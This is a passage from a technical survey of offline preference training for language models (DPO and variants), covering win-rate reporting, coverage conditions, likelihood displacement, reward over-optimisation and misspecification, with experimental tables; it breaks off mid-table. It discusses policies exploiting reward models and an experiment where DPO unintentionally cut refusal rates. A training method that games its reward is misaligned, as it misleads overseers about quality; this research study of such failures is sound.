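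Win rates are also hard to reproduce if the original judge is withdrawn or changed. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks have used as a judge, and providers can change hosted models without notice. Lushtaku and colleagues recommend open judges, which anyone can keep and rerun.

Their software can also compare a new model with many models from LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, instead of a single reference. It then estimates the new model's Elo rating. Differences between Elo ratings translate into win probabilities. In a test on 20 models, ratings based on the language-model judge differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, so these estimates show roughly how strong a model is but are too imprecise to settle a close comparison between two training methods.

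### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret a win rate only if the paper gives the following details, many of which Lushtaku, Don-Yehiya, Yang and their colleagues recommend reporting.

- The prompts, how many there were, and whether the training data contained similar ones.
- The temperature, top-p and length limit for the responses, and the number of training runs behind each figure.
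- The exact model or dataset that supplied the reference responses.
- The judge's exact version, its instructions and temperature, and any connection with the source of the training feedback.
- Whether the judge saw both orders, and how often its verdict changed.
- How the experimenters scored ties and verdicts that their software could not read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software silently counted unreadable first-round verdicts as wins for response A.
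- The raw win rate, any version corrected for length or style, and the average length of both sets of responses.
- A 95% interval, and a direct or prompt-by-prompt comparison for every claim that one method beats another.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2.0 results separately for hard prompts and creative writing, with and without style control, and gives confidence intervals. Publishing the responses and individual verdicts would let readers try another judge or recalculate the intervals without retraining the models.

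## How training on fixed responses can go wrong

A carefully measured win rate can show that a policy has got worse, but not why. Offline training can fail because the data leave out responses that matter, the chosen responses become less likely, training moves the policy too far, or the policy can't represent the raters' preferences. These failures often occur together, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

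### Responses that nobody judged

The DPO loss depends only on recorded responses, so a policy can have a low loss and still give most of its probability to a response that no rater has seen. *The Importance of Online Data* gives a condition that rules this out when the recorded responses came from the reference policy. The condition is called global coverage. It requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

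$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the best value of the regularised objective by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

This condition is very demanding because a policy could put all its probability on the response that the reference policy is least likely to write. $C$ must therefore be at least the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses, that is about $10^{470}$, and a guarantee multiplied by such a large number is worthless. Real policies can't represent every distribution over responses, so the constant that matters is smaller by an unknown amount.

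The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses three responses, A, B and C, and a reference policy that generates only A and B. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. A and B then each have only $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 9.5% must go to C. Since the reference policy never generates C, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity, even though the reward error on the data is tiny.

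Gopalan and colleagues object that this shows only that such a policy exists, and that DPO might never produce it. A toy experiment suggests the danger is real. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used a single preference pair to train a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence, then trained it on the pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the pair.

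Online training against a reward model needs less coverage from the data. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. The scores must be limited because a reward model that could give C an unlimited score would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers usually clip or normalise the scores anyway.

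#### An on-policy KL penalty

*The Importance of Online Data* proposes a repair called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs, but the policy also generates new responses during training. HyPO uses these responses only to estimate the KL divergence, which it adds to the loss as a penalty. It therefore isn't strictly offline, but it needs no reward model or new judgements.

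On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%, but each had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across three runs. On UltraFeedback, HyPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. Both methods trained only the last four layers. HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty explains at most part of the gap between DPO and PPO on that task.

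#### A chi-squared penalty

A KL penalty can still be too weak. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy would write once in a billion tries. The KL divergence can be as low as 1.7, because the logarithm shrinks the enormous ratio between the two probabilities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the average ratio itself:

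$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In the same example, this quantity is about 10 million. Apart from constants, it is the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues chose it because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. The model's average error on another policy's responses is at most roughly the square root of this quantity times its error on the reference policy's responses. Penalising the divergence makes training pessimistic, meaning that the policy avoids responses that the data barely cover.

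Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log z$ with $\beta(z+\log z)$, where $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and also clips the margin. Making a response ten times as likely raises its implicit reward by $2.3\beta$ under DPO but by $11.3\beta$ under χPO, so the policy can match a given reward with a much smaller change. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's ideal policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before, compared with roughly 11 times for χPO.

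Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference policy writes a decent response A half the time and rarely writes B or C, one of which is excellent and the other worthless. About 13% of datasets with 100 preference pairs contain neither B nor C, so they can't show which is better. The table gives the outcome when the fitted reward ranks B and C in the wrong order and $\beta=0.1$.

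| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fitted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40.1% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.47 |

DPO favors the risky response C and does worse than the reference policy, while χPO favors the safer A. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 would improve its average to 0.42, about the best it can do here. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate example, DPO improves far more slowly than χPO as the data grow, whatever its $\beta$.

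Huang and colleagues' general guarantee is that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the recorded responses came from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the ideal χPO policy. The best $\beta$ also depends on how well the data cover the policy that χPO should match, which a developer doesn't know. They also prove that no algorithm can offer such a guarantee when preferences can be cyclic.

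### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. If both responses start with a log-probability of −50, moving the chosen one to −55 and the rejected one to −62 gives the same loss as moving them to −48 and −55, but the first change makes the chosen response about 150 times less likely.

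Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even though the loss improves. The probability lost by one long response is negligible, since a response with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of only about $2\times10^{-22}$. Displacement matters because the same parameters also determine the probabilities of similar responses, so many good responses can become less likely together.

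#### When it is harmless

Some displacement is unavoidable in the usual set-up, where developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses. The reference policy then writes responses much like the chosen ones, so the average log-probability of the chosen responses must fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall and found that the win rate first rose and then dropped. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

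The probability may also go to a better response. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with two recorded responses and a third that no rater has seen. The policy represents each response with two features, and the second response lies halfway between the other two. If the first two have rewards of 1 and 5.5, the policy can extrapolate to a reward of 10 for the third. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the ideal policy then gives the unseen response a probability of 98.9% and lowers the probability of both recorded ones. The paper prints the rewards in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because that would make the unseen response the worst.

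DPO can learn which unseen responses are good only if the features that predict quality in the data also predict it for those responses. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In another simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, DPO made the missing ones more likely on average, although it had no information about their quality.

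#### When it does harm

Razin and colleagues found harmful displacement in nearly the simplest possible case. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The probabilities below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
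|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

In the last row, the displacement was harmless because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning. In the other rows, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. IPO produced similar results.

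This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each token also has its own list. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

Suppose these tokens differ only in how strongly they express disagreement, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement. A step of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 3, lowers the score of "No" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. "No" gains one point on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains four points on "No".

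For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium or high CHES scores. The higher the scores, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict the drop. Pairs with high CHES scores also tend to have longer rejected responses, so Razin and colleagues correct for length when they use the score to filter data.

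In their most worrying experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and they marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and they used a reward model to choose between them. DPO instead reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training a model on its own responses therefore doesn't prevent this failure.

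#### Repairs for displacement

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. This is a good reason to remove pairs of near-identical refusals from safety data, but a weaker reason to filter general chat data, where DPO usually improves the model and Razin and colleagues expect most displacement to be harmless.

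Filtering also discards at least 85% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. In its comparison on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, its method, MixDPO, did better than both DPO with an added fine-tuning term and DPOP, which adds a term to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps noisy pairs, but uses them as evidence about which direction is better instead of fitting a margin to them.

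Other repairs change the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that depend on the ratio between the new and old probabilities. To resist displacement, such a penalty must not reach its minimum at a ratio below 1, though a penalty that meets this condition may still fail. The paper's loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the cancellation of the normalising term in DPO. Without that term, the loss does not account for the probability of unseen responses, so the paper adds a regulariser.

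### Quality that rises and then falls

When a developer trains a policy against a reward model for too long, the reward model's scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by training against one reward model and treating a second one's scores as the true quality of the responses. One might expect DPO to avoid this problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

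Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a dataset of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With a small $\beta$, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

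The curves roughly followed a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the peak comes at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the experiment supports the hump shape more than this specific formula.

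Bigger models declined less than small ones, and models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with DPO or SLiC. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that training with the squared loss remains stable in long runs where training with the logistic loss collapses.

In direct methods, the implicit reward and the policy are the same thing. If training wrongly raises the implicit reward of an unseen type of response, the policy immediately becomes more likely to write it. Such errors often involve simple features. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained much more of the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Length isn't the whole problem, though, because adding a length penalty to the loss did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

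For models of the same size, neither the loss during training nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with win rate. This is another reason to choose between saved versions of a policy by win rate.

Huang and colleagues tested whether χPO resists over-optimisation, using a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates on the Reddit summaries, with standard errors over three runs.

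| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is much more forgiving of a bad setting, but its best result is no better than DPO's. Close to the reference policy, χPO with a given $\beta$ behaves like DPO with twice that value, which is too small a difference to explain the lower half of the table. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on larger models with $\beta$ at 0.003 and 0.005, so a value that works well in one set-up can ruin a policy in another.

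Two recent methods also use pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, which trains several DPO-like policies on separate parts of the data and combines them to favor responses on which they agree. Like χPO, PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy, but its proof assumes that training can set every probability freely. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) bases its pessimism on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting error margins around predictions without assuming a particular distribution.

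### A policy that can't represent the preferences

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any form, and Gopalan and colleagues show what can happen when it can't. They prove that DPO searches for the implicit reward that best predicts the raters' choices, among those the policy can express, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't matter if the policy can express the true reward. Otherwise the model is what statisticians call misspecified, and which reward fits best depends on the weights.

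Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, $\theta=0$, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. The second response has the highest reward, so $\theta$ should become negative.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first response's reward is higher by 1, and the difference between their implicit rewards is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta=1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 3.3, $\theta$ is about 0.3. This value of $\theta$ predicts the recorded choices perfectly, but it also makes the best response less likely.

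| | $\theta$ | First response (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.30 | 43.7% | 24.0% | 32.4% | 1.92 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | −0.15 | 28.5% | 38.4% | 33.1% | 2.05 |
| Regularised objective with the true reward | −0.18 | 27.7% | 39.3% | 33.0% | 2.06 |

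The DPO policy now favours the second-best response and has a lower expected reward than the policy it started from. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this, because it would maximise the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so DPO can fail in this way even when global coverage holds, here with $C=3$.

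In this example, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when the data is quite unbalanced. If the other two comparisons are equally common, comparisons of the first and third responses must be more than about 3.6 times as common as each of them. The example has one parameter, while language models have billions. The general analysis assumes a large $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The example proves that DPO can fail in this way but doesn't indicate how often it does.

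#### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each recorded response. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn. A penalty therefore pushes them towards values that would not change the policy in two-stage RLHF:

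$$\lambda\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\right\|^2$$

The sum runs over the $2n$ responses in $n$ pairs, and the gradient is taken at the reference policy's parameters.

In the three-response example, the penalty is zero when the first two responses have the same $\delta$. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and a remainder of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The policy fits the first part with $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, or −0.15, and the auxiliary numbers fit the remainder. This solution doesn't depend on how common each comparison is, as long as the data connect all three responses.

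The theory fits real datasets less well. UltraFeedback pairs contain roughly 120,000 responses, far fewer than a language model has parameters, so the gradients in the penalty will usually be linearly independent. The penalty is then zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. In practice, the auxiliary numbers can help only because the penalty is soft, a case the proof doesn't cover.

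The results are still encouraging. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They also trained it on part of MMLU-Pro itself, using correct answers as the chosen responses and wrong answers as the rejected ones.

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
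| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The starting model scored 25.4%. In a second test with three models, Gopalan and colleagues measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved this rate the most in 11 of 12 settings. The first test measures whether the model picks the right answer and the second whether it ranks recorded responses correctly, so neither is a win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of what a policy writes.

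### What unlimited clean data would fix

Unlimited preference labels for the same responses, all following the Bradley-Terry model exactly, would remove some over-optimisation. They would eliminate the effects of noise and stop the DPO loss from pushing the margin towards infinity on pairs where one response happened to win every recorded comparison. But the loss would still not account for unrecorded responses. Even a million raters preferring "No" to "Never" would provide no information about "Yes", so harmful displacement could continue.

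Unlimited comparisons covering every possible response would also remove these problems, provided that the policy could take any form and training reached the minimum of the loss. DPO would then find the best policy for the regularised objective. Chosen responses might still become less likely, but only because other responses offered a better balance of reward and closeness to the reference policy.

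Misspecification would remain even then. In the three-response example, $\theta$ stays at 0.3 however many comparisons the developer collects in the same proportions. To fix this, the developer would have to change which responses the raters compare, use a policy that can express the true reward, or train on an objective that measures the expected reward of the policy's own responses.

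## Direct and reward-model-based training compared on the same data

A reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs can't contain more information about the raters than the pairs do. Fitting one before training the policy can still help if the reward model extracts that information better than the policy's implicit reward does. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO also fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. The two methods differ in which rewards they can express and how easily training finds them.

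### Which route wins with unlimited data

Shi, Zhou and colleagues work through the possible cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses, and they judge the resulting policies by the regularised objective with the true reward. A reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains the best policy $\pi^*$.

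| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both routes reach $\pi^*$ |
| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO reaches $\pi^*$, RLHF may not |
| Too weak, same rewards as the policy can express | Too weak | Both routes do equally well |
| Too weak, fewer or more rewards than the policy can express | Too weak | Either route can win |

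When the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, RLHF recovers the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. DPO can settle on a worse one, as in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues. Collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses does not always fix this. When only the reward class is too weak, RLHF maximises the wrong reward, while DPO fits the optimal policy directly.

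When the policy class and the reward-model class are both too weak but can express the same rewards, DPO and RLHF fit the same function to the same data, so the second stage of RLHF returns the same policy as DPO. Online DPO with fresh labels can outperform both because it fits the reward on the responses that the policy generates. Shi and colleagues construct examples in which one class can express more than the other and the method with the smaller class performs better.

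A DPO policy is always the best policy for its implicit reward, and an RLHF policy is the best available policy for its fitted reward. Under perfect optimisation, the better policy is therefore the one whose reward is closer to the true reward.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak part, because a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose a response has an opening and an ending, and only the ending affects its reward, which is 2 if the ending is good and 0 if it is bad. The reference policy writes a good ending half the time after opening A and a tenth of the time after opening B. With $\beta=1$, the best policy must raise the odds of A over B by a factor of

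$$\frac{0.5\,e^{2}+0.5}{0.1\,e^{2}+0.9}\approx2.6$$

A reward model only has to recognise good endings. The policy must also learn how often each opening leads to one.

The experiments tested the cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The results matched the theory when only one class was weak. The experiments compared RLHF with online DPO, so they provide little evidence about training on fixed pairs.

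### How many comparisons each route needs

With limited data, direct and reward-model-based training can perform differently even if the reward-model and policy classes are both adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the reward. A reward model can learn this reward from roughly $k\log d$ comparisons. DPO needs roughly $d$, because its target for the first token also depends on how the reference policy tends to continue, which can involve all the features. If 10 out of 10,000 features matter, the reward model needs about 92 comparisons and DPO needs about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

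The result requires favourable conditions. Both methods are given the right parameters for the second token, and the reward model uses an estimator designed to find a few important features. With $n$ comparisons, the computationally efficient version of that estimator has an error bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, so in this example the reward model's proven advantage ends at about 1.1 million comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also object that the construction uses a non-standard reward model and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

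Experiments by Shi and colleagues give the conclusion some support. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once for general quality and once for safety. In both cases, a separate reward model learned more than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### Why one score is easier to fit

Iterative DPO often beats offline DPO even when both start from the same preference pairs. The usual explanation is that the policy learns from its own responses, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that part of the advantage also comes from the separate preference model that ranks them.

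To test this, they trained a Mistral 7B reward model on Anthropic's dialogues, treated its scores as the true rewards and relabelled the pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. They used 4,700 single-turn prompts for training and 2,500 for testing. The policy and the explicit preference model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters.

The explicit model gave probabilities on validation pairs that were closer to the true ones than those from DPO's implicit reward. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses to a prompt.

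Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the output layer. An explicit preference model turns the hidden state at the end of a response into one number. In Pythia-1.4B this takes about 2,000 parameters. The implicit reward adds up a log-probability ratio for every token, using an output layer with about 103 million parameters, so it has many more ways to fit a given set of labels. They prove that if a class contains $|\mathcal F|$ possible preference functions, including the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted function's average error is at most

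$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and the error is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger class has a weaker guarantee, though its actual error need not be larger.

A test with random labels shows the difference in flexibility. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a coin flip and trained both kinds of model for three passes over the data. The explicit model's training loss stayed near that of random guessing. DPO's fell almost to zero, while its loss on validation pairs with the original labels rose, so it had memorised the coin flips. The result held for several values of $\beta$. A model with a scalar output might still memorise random labels if trained for longer, since all its other layers were trainable too.

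The comparison of how well the two models fit real preferences is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the preference model than for the policies. After a single pass over the data, undertraining may explain some of the implicit reward's poor fit. The random-label test used one learning rate for both models.

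### The DP3O loss

Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), uses the explicit model without generating new responses. Let $\hat p$ be that model's probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one, and let $p_\theta=\sigma(m_\theta)$ be the probability implied by the policy. The loss for a pair is

$$-\big[(1-\alpha)\,\hat p+\alpha\big]\log p_\theta-(1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

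$\alpha$ sets the weight of the recorded label relative to the model's probability. At $\alpha=1$ the loss is the DPO loss, and at $\alpha=0$ it does not depend on the recorded label. The table shows the margin $m_\theta$ that minimizes the loss.

| Preference model's probability $\hat p$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.94 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |
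| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.41 | infinite |

Any $\alpha$ below 1 gives a finite target. The recorded label in the last row is probably wrong, and training with $\alpha=0$ moves the policy towards the rejected response.

At $\alpha=0$, DP3O has the same targets as d-DPO, which matches differences in reward. DP3O's cross-entropy loss puts less weight than d-DPO's squared loss on the exact size of large differences, since reward differences of 5 and 6 both imply a preference close to 100%.

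Zhang and colleagues also prove that training on the true preference probabilities gives a less noisy loss than training on single labels. A fitted preference model only approximates those probabilities, so DP3O reduces some noise but adds some bias, and it helps only if the model is accurate enough.

### Win rates on the same pairs

In the main experiment, all the policies started from Pythia-2.8B, and the Mistral reward model that had supplied the labels also scored the responses. In each of the three rounds of iterative DPO, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the explicit preference model selected the best and worst.

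| Method | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate over the chosen responses | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| d-DPO | 79.5% | 49.7% | 1.33 | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O beats DPO by 4 to 5 points. With 2,500 test prompts, the sampling error of each win rate is at most about two points either way, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead. Softening every label by the same amount does not help here, as two DPO variants that do so won only 71.2% and 73.5% of comparisons with the starting model. The improvement must come from the differences that the preference model has learned between pairs.

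DP3O still trails iterative DPO in Zhang and colleagues' results, though they call the two comparable in performance. Its win rate is only 1.6 points lower against the starting model, but almost 8 points lower against the chosen responses. DP3O closes about 70% of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in win rate against the starting model, 40% against the chosen responses and 35% in true reward. It is faster than iterative DPO but takes about two thirds longer than DPO.

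A further experiment helps separate the effect of the preference model from that of the new responses. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO, ranking the responses with the policy's own implicit reward. The table gives the average of the two win rates.

| | Implicit reward only | Explicit preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New responses over three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% |

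The explicit model adds 5 to 6 points, and new responses add 3.5 to 5. In this set-up, the two gains are similar in size, and neither makes the other unnecessary. The iterative method's result rose to 74.3% when it used the explicit model's probabilities instead of hard labels.

### Noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment after flipping 30% or 45% of the labels at random. Each cell shows the win rate over the starting model, then over the chosen responses.

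| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6%, 47.9% | 66.0%, 32.3% | 52.1%, 23.1% |
| d-DPO | 79.5%, 49.7% | 68.4%, 42.1% | 52.4%, 23.3% |
| DP3O | 82.7%, 53.2% | 71.4%, 47.8% | 54.2%, 25.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3%, 61.1% | 67.2%, 41.6% | 16.8%, 5.9% |

At 30% noise, DP3O overtakes iterative DPO on both measures. At 45%, iterative DPO collapses, getting worse with every round. The preference model has learned little accurate information, but the method still treats its choice of the best and worst responses as certain, and each new round starts from the policy the last one damaged. The offline methods do little harm because they learn almost nothing. DP3O does best among them at 54.2%, a small improvement over the starting model.

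Although this is a severe test, noise of roughly this size is realistic, given how often Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers disagreed. But the experiment flips labels at random, while people's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as preferring longer answers. A preference model would learn that pattern and pass it on with high confidence.

### A different judge and larger models

The synthetic judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which favours the explicit model because it assumes that formula. DPO makes the same assumption, so this does not obviously bias the comparison between them, but real preferences may not fit a single score so well.

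Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a Mistral 7B chat model as a judge that compares the two responses directly. They ran DP3O with three sources of probabilities.

| Source of probabilities | Accuracy | DP3O's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference model | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B trained as a judge | 68.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 2B prompted as a judge | 52.2% | 70.4% |

The explicit model remained the best source. But this test does not include DPO or iterative DPO, so it doesn't show whether DP3O keeps its lead when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. Oddly, a judge barely better than chance produced a policy that beat the starting model 70% of the time, so win rates in this test must depend on something besides label accuracy.

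The gains are smaller for the larger models that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.4% (6.2%) | 6.2% (4.6%) |
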